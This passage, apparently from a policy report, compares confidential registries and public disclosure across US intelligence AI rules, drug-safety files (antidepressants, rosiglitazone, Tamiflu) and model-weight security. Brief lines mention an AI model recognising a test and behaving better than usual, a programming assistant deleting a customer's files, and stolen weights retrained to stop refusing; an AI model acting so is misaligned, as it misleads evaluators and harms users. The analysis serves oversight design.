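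These rules would have met one of the six conditions for regulator-only disclosure quite well, because the public could read most of them. They did less to provide an independent check, because the inventories went to an adviser who works for the president, and neither document required agencies to send them to Congress, a court or an inspector general. The committees could have asked for the inventories under the general duty to keep Congress informed.

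The older cases also suggest that an inventory can be wrong. If the NSA had described its alert list in an inventory in 2008, it would presumably have written what it was telling the court, that the system checked new calls against approved numbers. Nearly nine in ten of the numbers had not been approved. The CIA's 20 success stories are a reason for caution about the expected benefits column, which each agency would have filled in itself.

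### The intelligence agencies' model registry

In January 2025 the outgoing director of national intelligence, who coordinates the 18 US intelligence agencies, signed a directive on AI. The directive, ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), provides for a central registry of the AI models these agencies use. Staff at any of the agencies should be able to search it, so an analyst at one could discover that another already had a good model for translating Farsi. Models too secret for this registry can go into separate ones. The directive generally does not apply to free public chatbots that an agency has not modified.

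This is a confidential registry in the strict sense, but it lists models, and agencies may use the same model for very different jobs. One agency could use a language model to summarise newspapers while another uses it to help decide whom to put on a watchlist, and an overseer would learn little about the second use from an entry that describes only the model. The directive therefore also requires each agency to keep a separate inventory of its restricted uses and to show it to the intelligence agencies' chief AI officer on request.

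The same officer has to choose the registry and decide what its entries contain. In July 2026 Federal News Network reported that it was unclear whether anyone held the post. The House committee's bill would establish the post in law. If the post is empty, nobody has clear responsibility for the registry or for requesting the inventories.

### What changed in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump replaced the Biden memorandum, NSM-25. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which almost certainly includes the framework and with it the inventories, the list of banned uses and the published count of waivers. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) calls the earlier memorandum outdated and says it burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates".

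NSPM-11 bars agencies from using AI for unlawful surveillance or to censor free speech, and commanders and agency heads remain accountable for this. But most of these uses were already illegal. EPIC, an American privacy group, wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. The 2024 rules were more explicit. They said, for example, that no AI system could make the final decision on an asylum claim, whereas an official reading NSPM-11 has to work out whether allowing this would be consistent with the Constitution and other laws.

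The memorandum does not require an inventory, but a new policy written under it could bring one back. It gave the White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to write this policy, which must include "reporting requirements". The committee sets security rules for the government's most sensitive computers, and Trump re-established it the same month (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*). The new policy should match the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate, and those rules include yearly inventories (*Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting*, 2026). The policy's writers could therefore adopt a classified version of the civilian inventory or decide that an inventory is inappropriate for secret work.

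NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex by the same date. NSM-25 had one too. If the annex covers only technical matters, such as how to protect a particular network, the public loses little. If it also covers when an agency may use AI to select people for surveillance, it would repeat the problem with Section 215, where people could read the law but not the government's interpretation of it.

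### Who can see the lists now

| Information | Who receives it | Position after June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of high-impact uses | Agency heads and the national security adviser | NSPM-11 removed the duty; the new policy may restore it |
| Number of waivers | The public | NSPM-11 removed the duty |
| Registry of intelligence agencies' models | Staff of the intelligence agencies | Uncertain |
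| Performance of each intelligence agency's AI | The agency itself | Required by law |
| Special access programmes | Congressional defence committees, or their leaders only | Unchanged, but the reports cover programmes and need not list AI systems |

The registry's position is uncertain because the directive behind it relies partly on older laws, which a presidential memorandum cannot repeal, and partly on NSM-25. The duty to track performance is more secure. A December 2025 law, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602 ("Artificial intelligence development and usage by intelligence community")* (2025), requires each intelligence agency to evaluate whether its AI is effective, safe, fair and lawful. But this section does not require the agencies to send the results to anyone.

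Suppose an intelligence agency starts using a model to flag airline passengers as possible terrorists, and the model often confuses people with similar Arabic names. Under the 2024 rules, the agency would have had to test the model, assess the risk of such mistakes and report the system to the White House. After June 2026 it might do all this anyway, because wrongly flagged passengers waste its officers' time. But a member of the Senate committee who wanted to know about the system would have to ask the right question, and the passengers would have no reason to suspect that a model was involved.

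The Senate committee has proposed a partial solution. Its bill would require the director of national intelligence to report any "novel" use of AI to both intelligence committees before an agency deploys it, and to review how agencies use AI to choose targets for lethal attacks. Early notice would be an improvement: the CIA's interrogations had already begun when the committee's leaders heard about them. But much would depend on what counts as "novel". An agency that had tried the passenger model at one airport could extend it to every airport in the country and argue that this was not a new use.

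The reports would also come from an official with more than one job. In October 2026 the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, also took charge of AI policy at the White House, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). His task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Under the 2024 rules, the intelligence agencies had to describe their riskiest systems to a White House official who did not run the agencies. Clayton now coordinates the agencies and leads the White House's work on AI, so it is more important that somebody outside the executive branch sees the list. Committees and tribunals like these could also inspect a confidential register of commercial AI (see "How the regulator itself is held to account").

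## What restricted drug-safety data shows

Medicines regulators receive much fuller information than the overseers of secret programmes usually get, and researchers have compared some of the regulators' files with what doctors could read. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) knew for years that antidepressants had failed in about half of their trials, while medical journals reported almost only successes. Europe now publishes many of the trial reports that it used to keep confidential.

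### Who can see reports of side effects

Trials before approval often involve only a few thousand people, so they can miss a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000. Pharmacovigilance is the search for such effects once a medicine is on sale. A doctor, patient or company that suspects a drug of causing harm sends a report to the regulator, whose staff look for problems reported more often than expected with one drug. Each report is only a suspicion, because someone who has a heart attack a week after starting a drug might have had it anyway.

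The European Medicines Agency (EMA) collects these reports in a database called EudraVigilance. A report has up to 272 fields, and the *European Medicines Agency policy on access to EudraVigilance data* (2025) lists which fields each kind of reader may see.

| Reader | Fields | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| EU medicines regulators, EMA and the European Commission | 272 | Authorised staff only |
| A company, for reports it sent in itself | 272 | Authorised staff only |
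| A company, for other reports | 228, or about 230 with the full written account of the case | A formal request and a confidentiality undertaking for the full account |
| Academic researchers | 228 | A research request and a confidentiality undertaking |
| The World Health Organization and regulators outside the EU | 134 | Regular transfers to the WHO; others must ask |
| Doctors and the public | 53 | None |

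The public can see which drug and which reaction a report is about, but only four of the 96 fields that describe the patient, and none of the test results. EMA withholds the rest to protect patients' privacy. It also replaces the international case number, which may contain a country code, because a rare reaction in a small country could identify someone. Anyone who requests more under EMA's access rules gets the same fields that the website shows.

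Researchers must explain their question and methods in at most 1,500 words, and everyone on the team must sign the undertaking. EMA does not judge whether the research is sound. It asks to see any article five working days before publication, but only for information, so it cannot block embarrassing findings. In April 2025 it clarified that only institutions in the European Economic Area qualify, so researchers elsewhere can see only the 53 fields available to the public.

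EudraVigilance removes fields from reports to protect patients, but anyone can still see that a report exists. The EU's register of police and border AI hides the whole entry from the public.

The US FDA moved its drug reports into a new Adverse Event Monitoring System on 11 March 2026. The system also takes in reports about vaccines, cosmetics and animal foods, according to CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS*. PharmTech (2026) reported that the system publishes reports in real time instead of every quarter. As in Europe, the public version leaves out the written account of each case. US law requires the FDA to publish its criteria for announcing a possible new danger, so outsiders can complain if the agency ignores them.

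### Sending the question to the data

Reports of side effects cannot show how common those effects are, because people who take a drug without harm rarely file reports. In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a system that could measure this from ordinary health records. That system, Sentinel, covers well over 100 million people, but the FDA does not hold their records.

Insurers and hospital groups keep the records on their own computers, in a common format, so that "admitted to hospital" means the same thing everywhere. When the FDA has a question, a coordinating centre writes a program to answer it and sends the program to each organisation. The organisation runs it, checks the output and usually sends back only totals, which the centre combines.

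One of the first serious uses of Sentinel concerned dabigatran, a blood thinner that the FDA approved in 2010 as an alternative to warfarin. Many reports of severe bleeding soon followed. Dabigatran might have been dangerous, or doctors might have been reporting bleeds because the drug was new, when they would not have reported them for warfarin, a well-known cause of bleeding. The FDA used Sentinel's pilot version to compare the two drugs. In November 2012 it announced that new users of warfarin had had 1.8 to 2.6 times as many bleeds in the brain, stomach or intestines per day of use as new users of dabigatran.

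This first comparison did not adjust for differences between the two groups of patients. A larger FDA study of older Americans in 2014 adjusted for such differences and found fewer brain bleeds with dabigatran but about 28 percent more bleeds in the stomach and intestines. Sentinel's quick answer to the FDA was therefore partly wrong, though still much better than a count of reports.

The drug's manufacturer neither holds nor analyses the data, so it has little chance to present them favourably. The FDA publishes its questions and results, but outsiders cannot simply send in a program to answer their own questions. Sentinel also misses any harm that does not lead to a diagnosis, a prescription or a bill. The EU has since built a similar network, DARWIN EU, and a confidential AI registry could use the same design (see "How the regulator itself is held to account").

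### Antidepressants in the files and in the journals

The FDA's files on drug trials are unusually complete because companies must commit to a plan for each trial before they know the results. A company registers every trial it intends to use to support an application, with a protocol that states which outcome will count and how the company will analyse it. The company later submits the results with the raw data, and the FDA's statisticians check the analysis. The company therefore cannot drop a failed trial or decide afterwards that a different outcome was the important one.

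Companies had no such obligations when they wrote for medical journals. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared FDA reviews with journal articles for 12 antidepressants, covering 74 trials and 12,564 patients. The FDA had posted its reviews of the four newest drugs online. For the other eight, the researchers used paper copies that colleagues had obtained through the Freedom of Information Act.

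The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and journals had published 37 of them. Of the 36 trials with negative or questionable results, 22 never appeared in print, three appeared as failures, and 11 appeared in articles that, in the researchers' opinion, made them look successful, usually by omitting the primary outcome and presenting a better one. The published articles therefore presented 48 of 51 trials (94 percent) as successes, while the FDA had judged 38 of 74 (51 percent) positive.

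The journals also exaggerated how well the drugs worked. The effect size, which is the difference between drug and placebo divided by the usual spread in patients' scores, was 0.31 in the FDA's files and 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher. The drugs still did better than placebo on average. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them.

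The FDA had complete information, understood it, and had the power to keep a drug off the market. Those are three of the six conditions for regulator-only disclosure, and they were enough for the FDA to decide whether a company could sell the drug. But doctors also had to decide whether a particular patient should take it or try therapy instead, and the record they relied on was misleading. Similarly, an AI regulator might correctly allow a model onto the market while hospitals and schools choose between models based on whatever the developers publish.

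Even the files that the FDA released had gaps. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* examined six antidepressants using documents obtained from the FDA under the same law. Those documents did not include the average change in patients' symptoms for nine trials in which the drug had not done significantly better than placebo.

Reporting has improved since. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants. They found that journals had accurately reported 47 percent of the newer drugs' unsuccessful trials, up from 11 percent for the older drugs, and had exaggerated the effect size by half as much. In 2005 journals had begun requiring companies to register trials publicly, and in 2007 Congress required companies to post many of their results. These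 rules probably helped, although four drugs are too few to prove it. Reporting on antidepressants may also have been unusually bad. *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials* found only mixed evidence of the same bias, with four of 24 trials unpublished.

Companies' press releases had similar omissions. When the FDA refuses to approve a drug, it sends the company a letter explaining why, and for decades it kept these letters confidential. In 2015 FDA staff compared 61 of them with what the companies had announced. In seven letters, the FDA said that more patients had died on the drug than in the comparison group, and only one company mentioned this. The FDA could see that the public was being misled, but its confidentiality rules kept it from correcting the record. In July 2025 it published more than 200 old letters, and in September it said it would release new ones promptly.

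### Rosiglitazone

The FDA had reached a judgement on the antidepressants that was unknown to doctors, whereas it had a worrying analysis of rosiglitazone and had not yet decided how to interpret it.

GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold rosiglitazone, a drug for type 2 diabetes, as Avandia. The FDA approved it in 1999 because it lowered blood sugar. The early trials were too small to show its effect on the heart, although heart and circulatory disease causes most deaths among people with diabetes. By 2006 annual sales had reached about $3.3 billion.

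In August 2006 GSK gave the FDA a pooled analysis of 42 trials of rosiglitazone, which suggested a risk to the heart. The FDA later told Congress that it had not discussed the data publicly because a study of patient records conflicted with them, and it had started its own re-analysis. It issued a safety alert on 21 May 2007. On the same day a medical journal published *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death* (2007), by Nissen and Wolski, who had found the danger without access to the FDA's files.

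Nissen and Wolski could do this because of a lawsuit about a different drug. New York State had accused GSK of hiding unfavourable trials of an antidepressant in children. A 2004 court settlement required the company to post trial results on a public website (Medical Xpress, 2010). Nissen and Wolski took 35 of their 42 trials from that site, and 26 of those had never appeared in a journal.

Nissen and Wolski counted 86 heart attacks among 15,560 patients on rosiglitazone (0.55 percent) and 72 among 12,283 patients in the comparison groups (0.59 percent). These totals can't be compared directly, because the trials differed in length and in how ill their patients were, and one large trial gave rosiglitazone to only a third of its patients. Nissen and Wolski compared the two groups within each trial and then combined the results. They found that the odds of a heart attack were 43 percent higher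 with rosiglitazone (an odds ratio of 1.43). The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.03 to 1.98, so the true increase could have been tiny or very large.

Nissen and Wolski acknowledged that their result was fragile. They had only summaries, so they could not see when each heart attack happened or whether the same patient later died. Classifying a few events differently could also have changed the result. They urged GSK to give the full data to an outside academic centre. Analyses by GSK, the FDA and Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, broadly supported their result, according to *Rosiglitazone*, a later re-analysis of the same trials.

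A large trial designed to study the heart then gave a conflicting result. In 2009 GSK reported that 321 patients on rosiglitazone and 323 on other drugs had died of heart or circulatory disease or been hospitalized with it. Critics attacked the trial's design, partly because patients and doctors knew which drug each patient was taking. The FDA had Duke University researchers review the cases again, and *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* notes that they confirmed the result. By then European regulators had suspended the drug. The FDA, which had restricted it in 2010, lifted most of the restrictions in 2013.

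GSK eventually let outside researchers analyse data on individual patients. In *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data*, Wallach, Wang and colleagues (2020) used data from 33 trials with 21,156 patients. In 26 of the 29 trials they could compare, they found more heart attacks in the patient records than earlier researchers had found in GSK's summaries.

| Analysis | Data | Odds ratio for heart attack (95% confidence interval) |
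|---|---|---|
| Nissen and Wolski | Public summaries of 42 trials | 1.43 (1.03 to 1.98) |
| Wallach and colleagues | Patient records from 33 trials | 1.17 (0.92 to 1.51) |
| Wallach and colleagues | The same records and summaries of 103 other trials | 1.09 (0.88 to 1.35) |

The increase in heart failure was clearer, with an odds ratio of 1.54. Rosiglitazone most likely causes heart failure, as the regulators had already warned, and probably raises the risk of a heart attack by less than Nissen and Wolski estimated, if at all.

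So outsiders with poorer data than the FDA's probably overestimated the danger, and some patients may have given up a drug that suited them. The detection model in "When disclosure to a regulator alone would be enough" leaves out the risk that more readers will raise false alarms as well as find faults. The FDA's silence did not prevent the alarm, though. Because the agency had said nothing, patients first heard about the danger from a journal article based on summaries. The agency could have told doctors in 2006 that it had conflicting evidence and was checking it. The publicity also did some good. In 2008 the FDA began asking makers of new diabetes drugs to rule out a large risk to the heart, and some of the trials that followed found drugs that prevent deaths from heart disease.

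GSK later gave outside researchers access to its trial data, but the limits on that access could keep them from tracing their own errors. Wallach, Krumholz and Ross (2021), in *The opportunities (and challenges) of using shared clinical trial data*, report that a reader asked whether they had counted too few deaths. They went back over their counts and found that they had missed deaths in four trials, in one case probably because GSK had sent an incomplete file. But they could not rerun the analysis to find out exactly what had gone wrong. They had worked on a secure server from which they could take only their code and summary results, their permission had expired around the time they submitted the article, and GSK had moved its data to a different platform.

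### Tamiflu

Governments stockpiled the antiviral drug Tamiflu in case of an influenza pandemic, and Britain alone spent more than £400 million on it. Governments hoped the drug would keep people out of hospital, partly because a 2003 article had pooled ten trials by the manufacturer, Roche, and concluded that it reduced complications such as pneumonia. Cochrane had relied on that article in its own review. In 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out to Cochrane that journals had published only two of the ten trials.

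Cochrane's reviewers asked Roche for its clinical study reports. Companies write these documents for regulators to describe a trial's plan, methods and results, and they can run to thousands of pages. Roche first offered access on condition that the reviewers keep even the agreement secret, and they refused. EMA gave them what it had, but it held only parts of many of the reports. After several years of pressure, Roche released the full reports in 2013.

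The new review, published in April 2014, found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms from 7 days to 6.3. It found no good evidence that the drug reduced hospital admissions or serious complications. Tamiflu caused vomiting in about one patient in 22. Taken as a precaution, it cut people's chances of developing influenza symptoms by about half.

The reports did not settle the matter. In 2015 another team, with funding that came originally from Roche, analysed patient-level data and found fewer hospital admissions and fewer chest infections needing antibiotics among patients who took Tamiflu. The team looked mainly at patients whose tests confirmed influenza, whereas the Cochrane reviewers had counted everyone who took the drug, because they suspected that it affected one of the tests. Doctors usually prescribe Tamiflu before they know whether a patient has influenza, so the Cochrane figures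 are probably the better guide to what a stockpile would achieve.

The FDA had been sceptical from the start. The American label said that Tamiflu had not been shown to prevent complications, but the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention told doctors that it could. Europe's label reported fewer chest complications. American and European regulators had come to different views, and the people buying the stockpiles could not read the evidence to see which was right.

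### How Europe opened its trial reports

EMA used to refuse requests for clinical study reports. In 2007 it turned down two Danish researchers who wanted the reports on two obesity drugs, saying that publication would harm the companies' commercial interests. They complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU bodies. The Ombudsman's office inspected the documents and concluded in 2010 that they contained no commercial secrets. EMA then released the reports and changed its policy.

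Under a further policy from 2014, EMA publishes clinical study reports on its own initiative once it has finished with an application. It removes commercially confidential passages and anything that could identify a patient, and readers must agree not to use the reports to seek approval for a rival product. The first reports appeared in October 2016. EMA suspended most of this work in 2018, when Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam, though it still published data on COVID-19 medicines. It resumed in September 2023 with new active substances and expanded to more kinds of application in 2025. It has not started publishing data on individual patients.

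PTC Therapeutics, which makes a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease, challenged this openness in court. Another company had asked EMA for one of PTC's study reports, and EMA agreed to release it after blacking out details such as batch numbers, laboratory methods and PTC's discussions with the FDA. PTC argued that the whole report was confidential because a competitor could use it as a guide to getting its own drug approved.

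The EU's Court of Justice rejected this in January 2020, holding that EMA did not have to presume that study reports are confidential. A company that wants to keep a passage secret must explain specifically how releasing it would cause harm that is reasonably foreseeable and not merely hypothetical. The court's adviser, Advocate General Gerard Hogan, had recommended the opposite, so the question was closer than the judgment makes it look. The drug lost its European authorisation in 2025, after EMA's experts decided that later studies had not confirmed that it worked.

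The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation goes further by requiring a company to put its study report in a public database within 30 days of a decision on its application. Every continuing drug trial in the EU has had to comply with the regulation since 31 January 2025. The FDA has been more cautious about such reports. It began a small pilot to publish them in 2018, released those for a single drug, and ended the pilot two years later. It does publish its own reviewers' assessments of the drugs it approves.

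### How far the comparison with AI goes

Rosiglitazone tablets sold in 2007 contained the same chemical as those sold in 1999, so researchers could pool years of trials. But AI developers may change a model every few weeks, and customers connect it to different tools, so a finding about one version or setup may not hold for another. The FDA spent nine months on rosiglitazone before it warned anyone, and some AI models have been replaced in less time. An AI model can also sometimes recognise a test and behave better than usual, which a drug cannot do.

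Doctors also broadly agree on what a heart attack is, and they share a dictionary of medical events with more than 80,000 terms at its most detailed level. Their counts still differ. Wallach and colleagues mention a trial for which one GSK document listed 48 deaths and another listed 96, because the first excluded deaths that occurred long after people had stopped taking the drug. AI has no comparable dictionary. If a programming assistant misreads an instruction and deletes a customer's files, one developer may record a safety incident and another a software bug. A regulator that wants to compare companies will have to define such events before it collects the reports.

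A clinical trial report is of little use to criminals, so Europe can publish most of it. The same goes for a test of bias in hiring software, but publishing a report on how far a model can help someone make a pathogen could be reckless, even with a few passages redacted. California's exemption from public-records requests treats both kinds of AI report alike. Since the PTC judgment, a European drug company has had to justify withholding each passage, and the same rule would suit AI reports. A company could easily justify withholding a pathogen protocol but would struggle to justify withholding the date of an incident.

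The FDA's practice of registering trials in advance is probably the most useful one to copy, and it works even if the register is confidential. Before testing a model, a developer would tell the regulator which dangerous capabilities it would test for, how, and what result would count as a warning, so it could not later report only the tests that went well. The FDA can insist on this because nobody may sell a new drug without its approval. California and New York do not require approval for AI models, so their legislatures would have to make registration a separate duty and penalise companies that ignored it.

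An AI regulator should also be free to publish its own short verdict. A statement that a model failed four of nine reliability tests would not reveal how the tests work, and a hospital could compare it with the developer's advertising. The FDA's reviews of antidepressants contained this kind of information for years, but Turner and colleagues had to get some of the reviews from people who had requested them under the Freedom of Information Act.

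Outside experts who examine a model in confidence will need to go back to it when somebody disputes their findings. Wallach and colleagues want researchers to keep access to trial data for a period, such as five years, after publication. For AI, this would mean keeping the exact version of the model the experts tested, and their test results, even after the developer has withdrawn the model from sale.

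## Model-weight security and what can be said about it in public

A developer that keeps old versions of a model so that outside experts can go back to them also keeps more copies of the weights that could be stolen. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, so the case for keeping secret how a company guards them is stronger than for almost anything else in a confidential file. But outsiders still need some way to tell whether the protection is adequate.

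### Why a theft is hard to undo

An advanced model is expensive to train but cheap to run. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cited estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra. Producing about 750 words with such a model cost less than half a cent. Someone who steals the weights pays only the running costs, and can use the model without the developer watching or retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer cannot update or withdraw a copy on somebody else's computers.

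RAND also noted that at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, had already leaked and could not be recovered. One was Meta's LLaMA. Meta gave the weights to approved researchers in 2023, and within about a week someone posted them online for anyone to download.

A stolen model loses some of its value over time. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) points out that once a frontier model has shown a new ability, the cost of reproducing that ability tends to fall as hardware improves and knowledge spreads. The thief mainly gains time, but that can be enough to do harm, because a criminal with a model that finds software flaws could use it before defenders had finished patching.

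A company's security details stay sensitive for longer than the model they protect. A developer may replace a model within months but keep the next one in the same buildings, on the same network and with the same staff. It may therefore never be able to publish its full security design safely.

### RAND's five security levels

The 2024 RAND study drew on interviews with more than 30 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories that range from software flaws to dishonest suppliers, bribery and armed break-ins. Attackers had already used the vast majority of them, though mostly against other kinds of target. RAND also defined five security levels, each based on the attackers it should withstand.

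| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try many targets at random | A second factor for logging in; basic staff training |
| 2 | Most professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and the company's own staff | A programme to detect insider threats; two independent layers of security |
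| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach level 5. It also warned that strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. Excellent software security does not help if a supplier keeps a less secure copy.

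The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state operations. They also disagreed about whether a company had to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people. RAND did not intend its levels as a standard for certifying companies. A company's claim to have reached level 4 rests on a judgement that other experts might dispute, so readers need to know who made it.

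### Four ways to govern security

Many developers publish some of their security plans. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with published safety policies in 2025, and these policies include measures to protect information. In most cases, nobody outside the company has to check that it follows its policy.

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, RAND researchers Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied the security rules for American industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and outlined four possible governance models for AI security.

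| Model | Who checks | What the public learns | Likely security | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards set by law | A federal institute, through audits, inspections and test attacks | Yearly trends without company names, and possibly the names of companies that break the rules | High | Heavy |
| Approval to supply the federal government | Accredited outside assessors, then a federal office | Nothing specified | Medium | Medium |
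| Certification by an industry body | Outside auditors, then a committee | Which models have certificates, and summaries of violations that companies fail to correct | Medium to low | Light |
| Voluntary cooperation with government | Companies themselves, with government help if they want it | Whatever companies choose to publish | Low | Light |

The mandatory model includes a confidential registry. Developers would use a secure portal to tell the institute about their models and the computing power used to train them. Those with the largest models would submit a security plan designed to withstand hostile states, while those with the smallest could certify themselves. Companies would also report quarterly on failed intrusions and how quickly they detected and responded to incidents.

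Mitch and colleagues do not choose between the models, because the choice depends on how dangerous one expects AI to become. But they found good evidence against letting companies certify themselves. The US health department relied mainly on self-assessment in the early years of its rules on medical records. When it began to audit a sample of organisations, it found many lacked basic safeguards. The Defense Department let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found some without multifactor authentication, which RAND requires even at level 1. Many defence contractors now need an independent assessment to win a contract.

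Industry certification has a different weakness, which is that the AI industry has no government-derived powers to enforce it. The electricity and payment-card industries run their own security schemes, but enforcement there has still depended on such powers. The public list of certified models is a good idea, however, and a legislature could add one to the mandatory scheme. A hospital choosing between two developers would learn more from that list than from yearly trends with the names removed.

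### Kerckhoffs's principle

Security engineers have long distrusted systems that depend on secrecy. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. An army can change a key in minutes, but replacing every unit's cipher equipment takes much longer.

Cryptographers publish their designs so that others can try to break them. The US government chose the Advanced Encryption Standard, which now protects much of the internet's traffic, after a public competition in which rival teams looked for weaknesses in each other's entries. The maker of the Mifare Classic, a chip used in travel cards in London and the Netherlands, kept its cipher secret. Researchers worked it out anyway and found that it was weak. In 2008 the company went to court to stop a Dutch university from publishing the results, but lost.

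The principle applies fully to the encryption that protects model weights and fairly well to the general design of a company's defences. RAND published its lists of recommended measures for all five levels, and a thief learns little from them about any particular company. From level 3 upwards, RAND tells companies to assume that an attacker may be an insider or may have studied the system for longer than the people who built it. A design that is safe only if no engineer ever describes it to an outsider is already unsafe, because engineers who know it will leave for other jobs.

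The principle works less well for a whole organisation, because an organisation has no single key. Its security also depends on where its buildings are, which suppliers have access and who is on duty at night, and a company cannot change these within minutes of a leak. Some defences also work only if attackers do not know about them. Level 3 includes honeypots, decoys that reveal an intruder who touches them, and publishing their locations would let intruders avoid them. At level 4, RAND expects a company to designate some details of its weight security as sensitive.

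Kerckhoffs wanted armies to design ciphers that would stay secure even if a manual was lost. He did not suggest that they publish the manuals, and an AI company can likewise follow his advice without publishing its floor plans. Level 4 requires four independent layers of security, and an auditor should not count the secrecy of the floor plans as one of them.

### What a company could publish, item by item

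The table shows how an invented developer might divide its security information.

| Item | Public statement | Confidential file |
|---|---|---|
| Security level claimed | RAND level 3 for all unreleased models | Evidence for each measure |
| Auditor and date | Name of the firm, which finished its tests on 14 March | Full report and names of the testers |
| Known exceptions | Two measures missing, due by 30 June | Which two, and what protects the weights until then |
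| Network design | Weights encrypted; two people must approve any copy | Diagrams, locations, suppliers and monitoring tools |
| Unresolved weaknesses | Whether any serious weakness is past its deadline for repair | Description of each weakness and the plan to fix it |

The security level is safe to publish in most cases. A foreign intelligence agency would learn very little from it, because it would not take a company's word. The best argument for hiding the level is that criminals might use a low one to choose which company to attack first. But customers and legislators most need to know when the level is low, and a company that has to admit to level 2 has a good reason to improve. If a model is particularly dangerous, the regulator could let the company delay publishing the level for a few months while it improves its security.

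The auditor's name and the date of the audit are also safe to publish. Readers can use them to find out whether the auditor depends on the developer for most of its income, and whether the tests took place before the company moved to a new data centre. However, publishing the name makes the auditor a target, because it holds a list of its clients' weaknesses, so it needs security to match. For the same reason, the individual testers should stay anonymous.

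It is harder to separate public from confidential information about exceptions. A company that claims to meet security level 3 without mentioning two missing measures is misleading its readers, but naming the measures could tell a thief where to look. Publishing the number of exceptions and the deadline for fixing them is usually enough. A company can say more if the exception concerns a type of attacker. When Anthropic introduced stricter protections for a new model in May 2025, it said publicly that they were not meant to stop the most sophisticated state attackers or certain insiders. This disclosed an important limit on Anthropic's promise without giving thieves information about a particular system.

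Developers should give the detailed network design to the auditor, and to the regulator if it needs it, but should not publish it. A few vetted experts could find most of the mistakes that publication would reveal, with far less risk. The regulator may do better to read the diagrams at the company's offices than to keep copies, since a registry of every developer's defences would be worth stealing.

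A company should keep weaknesses in its model-weight security confidential until it has fixed them. The publication deadlines for ordinary software flaws would not work here, because nobody outside an AI company can protect its weights, so publishing a weakness would help only thieves. The pressure to fix it has to come from the regulator. In the mandatory model that Mitch and colleagues outline, a company might have 30 days to fix a critical failure and 90 days to fix a moderate one, after which it could face fines or have to stop training. Their regulator could also publish the nature of an uncorrected violation, but it would be wiser to publish only the company's name and the missed deadline until the weakness is gone.

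The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission provides a precedent for this kind of split. It stages mock attacks on nuclear power plants to test their guards. It publishes yearly figures on how many tests it ran and how many the guards failed, but withholds the details of the weaknesses it finds.

### What the EU and California require

Neither the European Union nor California requires as much public information as the table suggests, although both make developers write about security.

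California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by outsiders or their own staff. It does not require them to name a security level or list exceptions, so a few general paragraphs could be enough. But developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, so the attorney general has something to enforce even when a developer's promises are general.

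Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models. Signatories must set a "Security Goal" that states which attackers, including insiders, their defences should withstand. They report to the Commission's AI Office on each model, describing their security measures and how far these match international standards or other guidance, such as RAND's 2024 study. These reports come close to stating a security level, but they go to the AI Office. The public gets at most a summary, and only where one is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks.

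| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Public text on security | The developer's approach to protecting unreleased weights | A general description of security measures, where necessary |
| Permitted redactions | To protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law | To keep safety and security measures effective and protect commercially sensitive information |
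| Explanation of redactions | Required, as far as security allows | Not required |
| Who has the full text | The developer | The developer and the AI Office |

California gives the public more information than the EU does, because developers must publish by default and justify what they remove, but the EU gives its regulator more. A Californian developer that redacts its framework does not have to send the original to anybody, so perhaps no official has read the missing paragraphs. The two approaches would work well together, with Californian rules on publication and a regulator that automatically receives the full text. Neither set of rules requires a developer to tell the public who last tested its security, or when, and adding that requirement is probably the easiest improvement either could make.

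### Two security failures in October 2026

In October 2026 the public learned of security failures at two leading developers, but not through routine disclosures by either company.

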